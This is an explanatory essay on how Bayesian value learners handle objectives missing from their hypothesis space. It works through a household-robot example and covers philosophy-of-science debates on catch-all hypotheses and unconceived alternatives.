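# Catch-all hypotheses and unconceived alternatives in Bayesian value learning

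## Learning an objective by Bayesian inference, and what the learner cannot represent

In Bayesian value learning, an artificial agent infers what a person wants from evidence, such as the person's behaviour, corrections or orders, and acts on what it infers. The agent, called a value learner, starts with a set of candidate objectives, which are functions that score outcomes by how good they are. Economists call such a function a utility function, and engineers call it a reward function or, with the sign reversed, a cost function. The learner assigns probabilities to the candidates, updates them as evidence comes in, and picks the action that scores best on average under those probabilities.

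Daniel Dewey proposed a design of this kind in *Learning What to Value* (2011). Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent on a single reward signal, which the agent may maximise in ways nobody intended. The LessWrong entry *Value learning* describes Dewey's alternative as giving the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a probability for each. The essay *What is ambitious value learning?* describes the larger hope that an agent that learned what people care about, instead of copying what they do, could do better for them than they do for themselves.

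The weakness of Bayesian value learning is its set of candidate objectives, because evidence shifts probability among the candidates but never gives any to an objective outside the set. Philosophers of science recognize the same problem with scientific theories. The true theory may be an unconceived alternative, one that fits the evidence but that nobody has yet formulated. One remedy is to reserve some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, the proposition that none of the listed candidates is true. Whether this helps a value learner, which has to act as well as form beliefs, depends on how the inference works and what is missing from the list.

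### A robot at a desk

A household robot faces a desk covered in papers. It can clear the desk, stack the papers, or leave them and ask the owner. It considers two objectives, speed and neatness, as explicit hypotheses, meaning that each has a stated content and scores every action. Together they make up the robot's hypothesis space. The robot assigns a credence (a degree of belief) of 0.6 to speed, 0.3 to neatness, and the remaining 0.1, its residual credence, to the catch-all.

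| Action | Speed (0.6) | Neatness (0.3) | Catch-all (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the desk | 10 | 4 | no stated value |
| Stack the papers | 6 | 9 | no stated value |
| Leave them and ask | 2 | 2 | no stated value |

The owner actually cares about the order of the papers, but the robot has no feature for that. A feature is a property of the situation that the robot can measure and use in scoring, such as the seconds elapsed or the number of loose sheets.

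### Prior, likelihood, posterior and choice

Write θ for an objective and D for the behaviour the robot observes. The prior, P(θ), is the robot's credence in θ beforehand. The likelihood, P(D | θ), is the probability that the person would behave this way if θ were the objective. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the credence afterwards:

P(θ | D) = P(D | θ) P(θ) / Σ P(D | θ′) P(θ′)

where the sum runs over every objective θ′ in the hypothesis space. To choose, the robot multiplies each action's utility under each objective by the credence in that objective, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest total.

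The likelihood needs a model of how people act on their objectives. The usual one, which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, examine at length, is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of an action a is

P(a | θ) = exp(β U(a)) / Σ exp(β U(b))

where U is the utility under θ and the sum runs over all available actions b. At β = 0 the person chooses at random; as β grows the person takes the best option almost every time. For a longer demonstration, the learner multiplies these probabilities over the observed steps, as *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) does for a robot that watches a human teacher.

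If we leave out the reserve for now, speed has credence 2/3 and neatness 1/3. Clearing the desk then has an expected utility of 8, stacking 7 and asking 2, so the robot clears the desk.

Now suppose the owner stacks the papers herself before the robot starts. Let β be 0.5, and suppose she had the same three options with the same utilities. She would have stacked the papers with probability 0.12 if she wanted speed and 0.90 if she wanted neatness. Seeing her stack them therefore raises the robot's probability that she wants neatness from 0.33 to 0.79. Stacking now has an expected utility of about 8.4, against 5.2 for clearing, so the robot changes its plan. Three such observations would raise the probability of neatness above 99%.

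The robot's Bayesian reasoning is correct, but its conclusion is false. The owner was putting her papers back in order. The robot cannot represent that, so it recorded that she was stacking papers and attributed to her the closest objective it could represent.

The likelihood can also go wrong by itself. To predict that an owner who wants neatness will stack the papers, the robot needs an account of how she turns wishes into actions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the likelihood is undefined without such an account, because any behaviour fits any objective given a suitable theory of planning. The owner might stack the papers because she wants neatness and acts sensibly, or because she wants a mess and reliably does the opposite of what would serve her. The robot cannot determine which is true by preferring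 the simpler explanation, since the two are similarly complex.

Researchers use the word misspecification both when the true objective is missing from the learner's set of objectives and when the learner's model of human behaviour is wrong. A catch-all over objectives addresses only the first problem, so a robot with a complete list of objectives could still misinterpret what its owner does.

Today's language models do not carry out this calculation. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then train the language model to score well on it. *RewardUQ* (2026) notes that such reward models "only make pointwise predictions", meaning that they give each answer a single score with no estimate of how far off it might be. Some researchers train several reward models and treat their disagreement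 as uncertainty, but this misses errors that all the models share. Developers also use written principles. Anthropic explains in *Claude's new constitution* that Claude uses that document to produce training data and rank possible responses. Neither method gives the finished model an explicit list of objectives with a probability for each, so the Bayesian learner is an idealisation, and results about it apply to language models only by analogy. The worry about omissions still has a close counterpart in language model training. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) turned Claude's constitution into a rubric of 329 separately scored items and used 89 of them to build the reward for their experiments. They aimed for broad coverage because changing the weight on one scored behaviour may shift unscored behaviours in uncontrolled ways.

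### Why a prior of zero stays at zero

If P(θ) = 0, the numerator in Bayes' rule is the likelihood times zero, so the posterior is zero however well θ predicted what happened. That posterior is the prior for the next observation, so the probability of θ stays at zero. If the robot starts by giving "she cares about the order" zero probability, it will still do so after the owner has rearranged the papers a thousand times.

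Cromwell's rule is the advice to give a probability of zero only to what is logically impossible. The statistician Dennis Lindley named it after Oliver Cromwell, who once begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it might be mistaken. The blog post *Musicians, drunks, and Oliver Cromwell* (2008) illustrates the rule with a drunk who claims to predict coin flips. An observer who starts out certain that this is impossible will remain certain after any number of correct predictions.

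The learner also cannot tell from the posterior that all its listed objectives predict badly. Because Bayes' rule divides by the sum over those objectives, only the ratio between likelihoods matters. If speed and neatness had predicted the owner's behaviour a hundred times worse, with probabilities of 0.0012 and 0.0090, the posterior for neatness would still have been 0.79. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) make this criticism of robot learning in general. They argue that even methods that track uncertainty use human input as evidence about which hypothesis is correct, without checking whether any of them is correct.

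A cruder model of behaviour would at least fail visibly. If the robot assumed that people always take the best option, and the owner left the papers alone, both likelihoods would be zero. The denominator in Bayes' rule would then also be zero, and the rule would return no answer. Boltzmann rationality gives every action some probability, so the rule always returns an answer.

Real systems often consider infinitely many objectives, but they can still leave some out. A common design scores a situation as a weighted sum of features, w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …, and spreads probability over all possible weights w. Any exact set of weights then has probability zero, which is harmless because the regions around it have positive probability. But leaving a feature out of the sum is equivalent to fixing its weight at zero with certainty. The designer thereby rules out every objective in which that feature matters,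 without having decided to. Recent work still starts from a given list of features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on how robots can query people about their preferences, assumes that some candidate set is available, whether it comes from an engineer, from training or from a language model.

A hypothesis space can be very large and still omit the person's actual objective. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant that helps people build houses in the video game Minecraft without knowing which house they have in mind. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies, but each is a finished arrangement of blocks in a grid. None of them can represent the objective of a player who wants to put the roof on personally or save it for last.

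### Three ways for an objective to be missing

An objective can be missing from the hypothesis space simply because nobody put it there. The desk robot measures elapsed time and counts loose sheets, so it could score "as neat as possible within five minutes", but that objective is not on its list. A longer list or a better search would include it. The robot can follow Cromwell's rule here by constructing the objective and giving it some probability. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) proposes that machines infer a person's values from that person's other values as well as from behaviour. Such a method could add many objectives to the list, but only ones that can be built from the concepts the machine already has.

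The robot's features do not capture the order of the papers. If two desks differ only in the order of two sheets in a pile, every feature has the same value for both. Any objective the robot computes from those features must therefore give both desks the same score, whatever the weights and however complicated the formula. The owner scores them differently, so no search over functions of those features can find her objective. Cromwell's rule doesn't help here, because the robot cannot assign a probability to a hypothesis it cannot state.

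The learner may also be able to refer to an objective only by a description, such as "whatever she really wants". The robot could still reason usefully with this phrase, as a detective can reason about "whoever broke the window" before having a suspect. It might conclude, for instance, that the owner knows more about the objective than it does, and that her answers would be evidence about it. But it cannot fill in the empty column of the table, because the phrase gives no score for clearing, stacking or asking.

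As a workable test, an objective counts as unrepresentable if the learner could not use its present features to compute a score for each action. The learner could score actions by "neat within five minutes", so that objective is representable and merely unlisted. It could not score them by the order of the papers. "Whatever she really wants" is a description that could refer to either kind of objective. If the owner really wants speed, the robot already has the right scoring function but doesn't know that the description fits it. If she wants the papers in order, the description picks out the right objective, but the robot still cannot score actions by it. The unrepresentable objectives are therefore the inexpressible ones, even when the learner can refer to them by description.

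Whether an objective is unlisted or inexpressible can depend on whether it is judged against a learner's features or its raw state. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2020) describes a robot arm that carries a cup over a laptop, risking a spill, until a person pushes the arm away. Distance from the laptop is not among the robot's features, so the person's objective is inexpressible by the test above. But the robot's raw state, 27 numbers in all, includes the positions of its joints and of the objects around it, and the distance is a function of those positions. The same objective is therefore only unlisted relative to all functions of the raw state, and the robot can learn the missing feature once a person guides the arm through suitable examples.

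Whether an objective can be represented depends on the language used, so a claim that an objective is unrepresentable is incomplete without a specified language. The desk robot scores outcomes only through its features, so it cannot express the order of the papers until a person or a learning procedure supplies a new feature. If its camera images already show the order, the repair is much easier than if an engineer has to add a sensor.

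Even a sensor might not be enough. According to *The Pointers Problem*, an essay on what it would mean for a machine to learn human values, people's values are functions of variables in their own models of the world, and those variables may correspond to nothing in the machine's model. Some correspond to nothing at all, since a person can sincerely want ghosts to be happy. Suppose the owner stacks her papers by how urgent they feel to her. A robot that could see the order would still lack the concept of felt urgency, so it might preserve yesterday's order after her priorities had changed.

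A description of the goal is therefore of limited use to the learner. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* objects that an instruction to learn whatever goals the human data indicate only looks simple, since somebody must still specify what counts as the human and how to infer goals from the data. The desk robot reserves its 0.1 for a description of this kind, "something other than speed or neatness". The description is true of the owner, but the robot can't use it to predict what she will do next, so it has no likelihood to use in Bayes' rule.

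## The catch-all hypothesis and its missing likelihood

The robot's difficulty also arises in philosophy of science, where the question is how a scientist should treat a theory that nobody had thought of when the evidence came in. Philosophers call this the problem of new theories. In *The Problem of New Theories*, Aronowitz gives the example of a tenant who finds pears in the fridge and concludes that her roommate probably went shopping. Then she notices that the pears have leaves and no stickers, and it occurs to her that a friend who grows pears may have come by. Bayesian updating cannot add the friend's visit to her list of hypotheses. If the list had included "something else" from the start, she could give the visit a share of that hypothesis's probability.

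### From Glymour back to Shimony

Clark Glymour (1980), in *Why I Am Not a Bayesian*, approached the problem through evidence that is older than the theory it supports. In 1915 Einstein cited a slow drift in Mercury's orbit as evidence for his theory of gravity. Astronomers had established the drift more than half a century earlier. Other physicists found the argument very strong, but a Bayesian has trouble explaining why. Someone who already knows a fact e gives it a probability of 1. Its likelihood under the new theory is then also 1, so Bayes' rule leaves the theory's probability unchanged.

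One repair is to ask how probable e would have seemed to someone who did not yet know it. That person would have averaged over the theories then available, T₁ to Tₖ:

P(e) = P(T₁) P(e | T₁) + … + P(Tₖ) P(e | Tₖ) + P(none of these) P(e | none of these)

Glymour wrote, "The problem is with the last term." That term is the probability that Mercury's orbit would drift as it does if every available theory were false, and Glymour could find no Bayesian reason to leave it out.

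In *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), John Earman described new theories as "shaved off" from the catch-all, which holds probability for them until somebody thinks of them. He objected to limiting the problem by applying Bayesian methods only between scientific revolutions, when the list of theories is stable. If every withdrawal from the catch-all counts as a revolution, he argued, revolutions happen "with monotonous frequency", as Aronowitz quotes him. Earman's list of where new possibilities come from, which de Canson (2024) quotes in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, includes everyday sources such as conversations with friends, idle speculation and dreams.

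Glymour and Earman were responding to the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony, who named the catch-all in his 1970 essay "Scientific Inference". De Heide (2021), in *Bayesian learning*, finds the idea in a slightly earlier discussion by the statistician Leonard Savage, and notes that Shimony credited part of his approach to Hilary Putnam and Harold Jeffreys.

Shimony called his position tempered personalism. Personalists hold that probabilities are a person's degrees of belief, which may start almost anywhere as long as they obey the probability rules. Shimony added the constraint that any seriously proposed hypothesis should start with enough probability to have a chance of beating its rivals. He restates this constraint in *Vindication*, a reply to the philosopher Paul Teller, who had complained that "seriously proposed" was vague. Shimony answered that a proposal is serious if it is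 made in circumstances that have favoured good guesses in the past, and he preferred to read this generously, without asking for credentials.

The catch-all contains whatever fails that test, along with whatever nobody has proposed. Shimony assigned it no probability. He treated each investigation as setting up "a kind of 'local' universe of discourse", inside which the scientist calculates probabilities for the serious proposals. The desk robot, by contrast, gives its catch-all a credence of 0.1. Even if we grant for now that somebody can defend that figure, the robot cannot update it.

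### An average over unknown objectives

Let θ₁, …, θₙ be the explicit hypotheses, no two of which can be true together. Write C for the catch-all:

C = not (θ₁ or θ₂ or … or θₙ)

The prior of the catch-all hypothesis C is the probability left over by the explicit hypotheses, 1 − [P(θ₁) + … + P(θₙ)]. Adding C makes the list logically complete without requiring the robot to generate any new specific hypotheses.

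Bayes' rule also needs the catch-all's likelihood, P(D | C), for the observed behaviour D. Call the unlisted objectives U₁, U₂ and so on. Then

P(D | C) = P(D | U₁) P(U₁ | C) + P(D | U₂) P(U₂ | C) + …

The likelihood of the catch-all hypothesis is the average of the likelihoods of all the unlisted objectives, weighted by how probable each would be if the true objective were not on the list. To compute it, the robot would need to know what the unlisted objectives are, what behaviour each predicts, and how probable each is, and with that knowledge it could list them.

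In 1890, a physicist's catch-all covered both quantum mechanics and every crackpot theory that anyone would ever propose. The philosopher Wesley Salmon concluded in 1990 that the catch-all is a hypothesis "only in a Pickwickian sense", meaning in name only.

The likelihood of the catch-all is a weighted average of the likelihoods of the unlisted objectives. There is nearly always an unlisted objective that would explain the evidence perfectly, but this doesn't show that the catch-all's likelihood is high, because that objective may carry little weight in the average.

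### What one correction does to the robot's beliefs

Return to the robot with its credences of 0.6 in speed, 0.3 in neatness and 0.1 in the catch-all. It starts stacking the papers. The owner lifts a sheet off the pile and puts it back where it was. Suppose the robot's model of her behaviour gives this correction a probability of 0.02 if she wants speed and 0.05 if she wants neatness. Write x for its probability under the catch-all. Then

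P(C | correction) = 0.1x / (0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1x) = 0.1x / (0.027 + 0.1x)

The robot's new credences, rounded to whole percentages, depend on x as follows.

| x | Speed | Neatness | Catch-all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 56% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 43% | 54% | 4% |
| 0.03 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 19% | 65% |
| 1 | 9% | 12% | 79% |

If x is 0.01, the robot should be more confident in its list than it was before the owner intervened. If x is 0.5, it should think the list is probably wrong. The catch-all gains probability when x is above 0.03, the correction's average probability under speed and neatness, and loses it when x is lower. The ratio of speed's probability to neatness's is 4 to 5 in every row, because x affects only the denominator they share.

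The robot cannot even tell whether the correction supports neatness. Norton, in *Challenges to Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, points out that the support evidence gives a hypothesis depends on how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The rules of probability do not supply this ratio, he notes, so someone has to assume it. "Neatness is false" covers the catch-all as well as speed, so the ratio depends on x. The correction raises the robot's credence in neatness above the original 0.3 if x is below 0.23, and lowers it if x is higher.

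Treating outcomes as equally likely doesn't give the robot a neutral value for x, because the result depends on how it sorts the owner's possible actions. If it treats "she corrects me" and "she doesn't" as equally likely under the catch-all, x is 0.5 and the catch-all's posterior is 65%. If it instead distinguishes nine kinds of correction, and treats these and "no correction" as ten equally likely outcomes, x is 0.9 and the posterior is 77%, even though the owner has done the same thing in both cases.

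Setting x to 1 is worse. The probabilities of a correction and of no correction must add up to 1, so the catch-all cannot give both of them a probability of 1. A robot that ignored this and treated the catch-all as giving every observation a probability of 1 would eventually reject any list of objectives. Even if its listed objectives gave a probability of 0.9 to everything the owner did, 21 observations would raise the catch-all's probability from 10% to just over half. Shimony similarly warned that scepticism blocks scientific inquiry altogether if the mere suspicion of an unspecified bias is enough to undermine every test of a hypothesis.

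The robot could also set x to 0.03, which would leave the catch-all at 10%. To keep it there, the robot would have to reset x after every observation to match the average likelihood under its listed objectives. It would then never treat anything the owner did as evidence that the list was incomplete.

A good value of x for one correction would not determine x for the next one either. Suppose the catch-all consisted of two equally probable objectives: the owner cares about the order of the papers and corrects the robot with probability 0.9, or she wants quiet and corrects it with probability 0.1. For the first correction, x is 0.5. That correction makes order nine times as probable as quiet, so x is 0.82 for a second correction. x changes because it is an average weighted by the probabilities of the objectives, which change with each correction. A robot that does not know what is inside the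 catch-all cannot calculate the new weights.

Some Bayesians accept all this and carry the unknown quantities through the calculation as symbols. De Heide objects that it is unclear what the symbols stand for. A probability that is definite but unknown has limits, whereas one with no definite value may have none. In the desk example, if the prior of the catch-all is exactly 0.1 and x is some number between 0 and 1, the posterior of neatness is between 12% and 56%, a wide range that the robot can still use. If the prior is also left as a symbol, the lower limit for neatness drops to zero, and the catch-all's posterior could be almost anything.

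### Comparing only the listed objectives

Salmon proposed to do without the troublesome number. Scientists, he argued, rarely judge a theory in isolation. They choose between the theories they have, and for that they need only a ratio:

P(θ₁ | D) / P(θ₂ | D) = [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] × [P(D | θ₁) / P(D | θ₂)]

The ratio for speed against neatness is (0.6 / 0.3) × (0.02 / 0.05), or 4 to 5. The catch-all doesn't appear in this calculation, so the robot can compute the ratio exactly, and it will remain correct whatever anyone later finds in the catch-all.

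The robot can only conclude that, if the owner wants one of these two things, neatness is somewhat more likely. *G.A. Barnard* (2015), a blog post about a debate among statisticians on the "catch-all factor", gives an example of such a conditional conclusion. A chemist tries to measure the melting point of californium. The chemist can use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible value from the thermometer reading, assuming californium has a melting point. But californium might pass straight from solid to vapour, or soften gradually like glass, and the calculation gives no probability for either.

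Forgetting the condition can produce posteriors that add up to more than 1. Without the catch-all, speed and neatness have posteriors of 4/9 and 5/9, which add up to 1. Suppose an engineer then suggests that the owner cares about the order of the papers. This new objective takes a prior of 0.05 from the reserve, and the correction has a probability of 0.5 under it. If the robot keeps the old denominator, 0.027, the new objective gets a posterior of 0.05 × 0.5 / 0.027, or 0.93, and the three posteriors add up to 1.93. Glymour derived this kind of contradiction in general form, showing that it results from dropping the last term from his sum.

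Ratios also don't show when every listed hypothesis does badly. In the early nineteenth century, physicists disagreed about whether light consists of waves or particles. In 1831 the Scottish physicist David Brewster drew attention to dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight that had passed through certain gases. Neither theory could explain why a gas would block one precise colour and let very similar colours through. A physicist who only compared waves with particles would have learned little from the lines. In hindsight they were evidence for something outside both theories, because explaining them required a new physics of the atom.

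The consequences are more immediate for a value learner, because it acts on its comparison. At odds of 4 to 5, stacking the papers has an expected utility of about 7.7 and clearing the desk about 6.7. The robot therefore keeps stacking, which is exactly what the owner interrupted, whether the chance that its list is wrong is 4% or 65%. Salmon's method soundly ranks the objectives the robot knows, but it gives the robot no way to detect that the list may be wrong and the ranking may not matter.

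### Ignoring a remainder that looks improbable

A designer can't justify ignoring the catch-all just by giving it a small probability, even if the listed objectives take up 99.9%. Bayesian historians and philosophers of science have often reasoned that very improbable theories can be ignored, but *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) shows that this reasoning is invalid.

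Their main example is an urn with 10¹⁵ balls, filled according to one of 26 recipes named after the letters of the alphabet. Recipe A has a prior probability of about 1/2, B about 1/4, and so on down to Z, at about 1.5 in 100 million. Under each recipe from A to Y, one ball is marked Z and all the others are marked with the recipe's letter. Under recipe Z, all the balls are marked Z.

To save effort, someone drops recipes X, Y and Z, whose priors total about one in ten million. Then a Z ball comes out of the urn. The remaining recipes all gave this the same tiny probability, so the simplified calculation leaves the probability of recipe A at about 0.5. The full calculation lowers it to about 3 in 100 million and makes recipe Z almost certain. (The paper prints a figure ten times higher for recipe A, apparently because of an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) The simplified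 calculation cannot give this result because it leaves out recipe Z.

Fitelson and Thomason also prove that dropping improbable alternatives causes only a small absolute error in the probability of the evidence given that A is false, which is why the shortcut looks safe. But Bayes' rule uses ratios of probabilities, and the relative error can be large. In the urn example, the true value is about 3 in 100 million and the shortcut gives about 1 in 10¹⁵, so the true value is about 30 million times as large.

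They also give a less artificial case. The hypothesis that the Earth is roughly a sphere, resting on nothing, starts with a probability of 0.999999, but every photograph and measurement from space then shows a planet with four corners. Nobody has proposed a tetrahedral Earth, even to reject it. If that theory had a prior of one in ten million, the evidence from space would lower the sphere's probability to about one in a thousand, while a calculation that left out the tetrahedron would keep it at 0.99999.

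Ignoring the remainder is safe if the learner is certain that no unknown hypothesis explains the evidence, but including a catch-all rules out that certainty. It is also safe if at least one of the known hypotheses used in the calculation made the evidence reasonably probable. A value learner can check this second condition without knowing x, because x cannot exceed 1 and the catch-all therefore adds at most its own prior to the denominator. If speed had given the correction a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.02, the listed objectives would have contributed 0.315 and the catch-all at most 0.1, so the catch-all's posterior would have been at most about 24%.

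The same check shows that a small reserve can quickly stop being negligible. If the robot's reserve is cut to 0.001 and the rest is shared between speed and neatness in the old proportion, the catch-all has a posterior of at most 3% after one correction. Two more corrections of the same kind raise that ceiling to about 96%, if the corrections are independent of one another given the owner's objective. The robot does not know how close the true posterior is to the ceiling, but it can no longer justify ignoring the catch-all by pointing to the small initial reserve.

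### Whether a catch-all is a defective proposition

Many philosophers go further and conclude from the missing likelihood that a proposition such as "none of the above" is not fit to have a probability at all, and that Bayesians should define their probabilities only over the hypotheses under discussion. De Canson reconstructs the argument in three steps. First, we don't know the content of a catch-all. Second, if we don't know a proposition's content, we can't tell how it relates to the evidence, and so can't give it a probability. Third, we should not use propositions that we can't give probabilities to.

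The middle step is the weak one, because a person can know something useful about a catch-all without knowing its content. De Canson imagines someone holding a wrapped book who has never heard of short stories and can think of only two things it might be, a novel or a collection of poems. The giver is known for loving experimental literature, so the receiver has good reason to think the book is probably neither, even without being able to name another kind. Similarly, a physicist who knows how many successful theories have collapsed may be confident that the current ones will too.

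De Canson adds that explicit hypotheses often have the same faults. To a layperson who hears that the candidates for a theory of fundamental physics are supersymmetry and quantum gravity, those names may mean no more than "something else" does. Experts who understand two theories may still be unable to say which the evidence favours. If Bayesians gave up every proposition whose probability is hard to assess, they would have little left to work with.

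In standard probability theory, anyone who assigns a probability to a proposition also assigns one to its negation, so the catch-all is not optional. A robot with a credence of 0.9 in "speed or neatness" has a credence of 0.1 in "neither", whether or not its designers wrote that down. They can avoid this only by treating all the robot's probabilities as conditional on the list, as Shimony did, but then the robot has no unconditional credence that the list is right.

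This seems to me too quick a victory only if one takes it to cover the likelihood as well.

The examples mostly show how someone can reach a credence in the catch-all itself, but Salmon's complaint was about its likelihood. De Canson quotes him as writing "probability of" the catch-all where he wrote "likelihood on" it. De Canson does address the link to evidence, replying that what we know about a catch-all is sometimes just what we need to connect it to the evidence. That holds for the giver's tastes, but not for every observation. If the parcel weighs three kilograms, the receiver may have no idea how likely that is for a kind of book they have never heard of.

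Catch-alls are therefore not defective as such, but the robot still needs a source for x. The content of "neither speed nor neatness" won't provide one, though information about similar cases might. Suppose the manufacturer has records from 200 homes where engineers later discovered that a robot had lacked the owner's real objective, and in 60 of them the owner had put something back as this owner did. The robot could then set x to 0.3, and the correction would raise the probability of its catch-all from 10% to about 53%. But the records cover only the omissions that engineers eventually found, and owners may react differently to the ones that nobody has found yet.

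## The argument from unconceived alternatives, applied to objectives

The manufacturer's records come only from homes where the robot's list turned out to be wrong, so they can't show how often lists are wrong. The philosopher Kyle Stanford took up the corresponding question about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued from history that today's scientists are probably overlooking serious alternatives to their best theories and therefore shouldn't believe those theories.

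### Stanford's argument step by step

1. Scientists often support a theory by eliminating its rivals.
2. This method is reliable only if they have considered every serious rival.
3. Past scientists repeatedly failed to conceive of serious rivals, including the theories that later replaced their own.
4. Today's scientists therefore probably fail in the same way, and shouldn't believe a theory just because it is the only one left.

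Elimination works well when the list of possibilities is complete. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation for the mixed record*, gives the example of a detective investigating a murder in a secluded manor with five suspects. If the evidence clears four, the fifth did it. *A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* (2022) describes someone who knows nothing about computers trying to work out why one has broken down. That person could rule out every cause they can think of and still miss the real one. Stanford thinks scientists who study the structure of matter, the remote past or distant parts of the universe are more like the person with the broken computer than the detective.

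Stanford's main evidence comes from three nineteenth-century biologists who tried to explain heredity. Ruhmkorff (2011) summarises the cases in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*. Charles Darwin assumed that parents' features directly cause the similar features of their children, and did not consider that some hereditary material might cause both. Francis Galton did not consider that the effect of one unit of heredity might depend on the others. August Weismann did not conceive of a way for a specialised cell to keep a full copy of the organism's hereditary information. Stanford chose biology because he expected such failures to be harder to find there than in theoretical physics. He also lists longer chains of replacement, such as the explanation of disease by imbalanced humours, then bad air, then germs.

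An older argument, the pessimistic induction, generalises about theories instead of scientists: most successful past theories turned out to be false, so today's probably will too. Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, regards Stanford's argument as an induction of the same form, combined with the familiar point that evidence can fit more than one theory. On this view, anyone who can answer the pessimistic induction can also answer Stanford.

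Magnus disagrees. A defender of current science can answer the pessimistic induction by pointing out that today's theories are better tested than their predecessors. To answer Stanford in the same way, the defender would have to argue that today's scientists are better at thinking of alternatives, and successful tests of a theory don't show that.

### Unborn hypotheses and the best of a bad lot

The worry is much older than Kyle Stanford's evidence for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces it to John Stuart Mill, who wrote that a thousand other hypotheses might fit the facts as well as the known ones, but that "our minds are unfitted to conceive" them. The physicist Pierre Duhem similarly argued that refuting the particle theory of light would prove the wave theory only if light could not be anything else.

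Lawrence Sklar gave unconceived theories a name in his 1981 paper "Do Unborn Hypotheses Have Rights?" He assumed that there are "vast numbers of perfectly respectable scientific hypotheses" that nobody has yet thought of, and asked how anyone could assign prior probabilities to the few known hypotheses while leaving some probability for an indefinite number of unknown ones. Stanford criticises him for assuming that the unborn hypotheses exist. Muntean (2025) adds that Stanford's argument is about what scientists fail to conceive, while Sklar's is also about whether the theories are true.

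Bas van Fraassen (1989) made a similar argument against inference to the best explanation, the practice of concluding that whatever best explains the evidence is probably true. The best explanation available may be the best of a bad lot. To believe it, a person must already think that the truth is probably among the explanations considered, and comparing those explanations can't establish this.

*Reasonable Doubt from Unconceived Alternatives* (Jellema, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example adapted from Finnur Dellsén. Someone comes home to a broken lock and overturned furniture, and the only explanation they can think of is that aliens danced wildly to ska music. This is a better explanation than "something else happened", which doesn't explain the broken lock at all, so a rule that always accepts the best explanation would accept it. Peter Lipton proposed accepting the best explanation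 only if it is also good enough. That would exclude the aliens, but "something else" still couldn't compete with an explanation that is good enough but false.

Van Fraassen's argument requires only that scientists could be choosing from a bad lot of theories, whereas Stanford offers historical evidence that they have done so. Stanford's argument is therefore more informative if the history supports it, but also easier to attack.

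### How the catch-all limits confidence in the survivor

Ruhmkorff restates the argument in Bayesian terms in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2015). Write H for the theory that survives elimination and E for the evidence that eliminated the other listed theories. If E is as probable under the catch-all, C, as under H, then

P(H | E) = P(H) / [P(H) + P(C)]

Suppose the owner's behaviour rules out speed. Neatness began at 0.3 and the catch-all at 0.1, so neatness rises to 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%. Further evidence against speed can't raise that figure, because speed's probability is already zero.

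Stanford's conclusion makes this limit much lower. If there is probably an unconceived theory at least as plausible as H, the prior of C should be at least about as high as H's, because C includes that theory. The probability of H then cannot rise above about one half. If there were three such theories, the limit would be about one quarter.

Elimination can justify high confidence in the surviving hypothesis only if the catch-all's prior is very small. Jellema notes that Bayesian writers on criminal law have proposed convicting only when the probability of guilt reaches 0.9, 0.95 or even 0.99. For neatness to reach 0.95 by elimination alone, the catch-all's prior could be at most about 0.016, which is one nineteenth of the prior of neatness.

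Evidence less probable under C than under H would raise the limit, but judging this requires the catch-all's likelihood, which is missing. Ruhmkorff therefore finds that Stanford's argument blocks confidence both by giving the catch-all a high prior and by removing the means of lowering it. Discovering one of the missing theories doesn't solve the problem, since there may be more, and the discovery might even be a reason to expect them.

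### Where the induction applies

Stanford says that his doubts should not extend to every scientific claim, but also that they threaten virtually all fundamental theories about remote parts of nature. Magnus accepts only the narrower version and would apply the argument case by case, wherever a theory rests on elimination and scientists have no good reason to think they have considered every serious rival. The argument would not apply to astronomers' belief that gravity bends the light of distant stars. Eclipse observations show that our sun bends light, and our sun is a typical star, so the belief doesn't depend on eliminating rivals.

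Magnus also questions Stanford's view that an alternative is serious if scientists eventually accept it. In 1785, physicists had observed only objects that move far too slowly to reveal the effects of special relativity, so they could reasonably have dismissed the theory as a fantasy if someone had proposed it. Magnus compares it to the idea that we live in a computer simulation. People who woke up outside the simulation would accept that idea, but that doesn't oblige anyone to take it seriously now.

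*A conceptual problem for Stanford's New Induction* develops this difficulty. If an alternative must be plausible by today's standards, most of the theories on Stanford's list no longer qualify. Nobody now believes, for example, that bad air causes disease. Each chain of replaced theories then supplies only one missed alternative, the current theory. If the alternative must have been plausible to scientists at the time, a historian has to show that they would have taken it seriously had they heard of it. Eighteenth-century physicists lacked most of the evidence and background theory that make the quantum account of light believable. The objection means that a list of replaced theories cannot by itself show that past scientists failed to consider serious rivals, though they may have.

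Ruhmkorff (2011) objects that scientists' failure to think of alternatives doesn't show that more alternatives exist. Similarly, being bad at spotting tigers doesn't show that there are always tigers to spot. Ruhmkorff adds that Stanford's sample is biased, because Stanford studied successive theories of the same phenomena. Scientists can now accept at most one theory in each series, so the others were bound to count as failures.

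The number of serious alternatives also affects what the failures show. Suppose there were only five serious theories of heredity and biologists had discarded four. That record would be a reason for confidence in the fifth. If there were five hundred, the same record would support Stanford's pessimism. Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford's history does not show which situation scientists are in.

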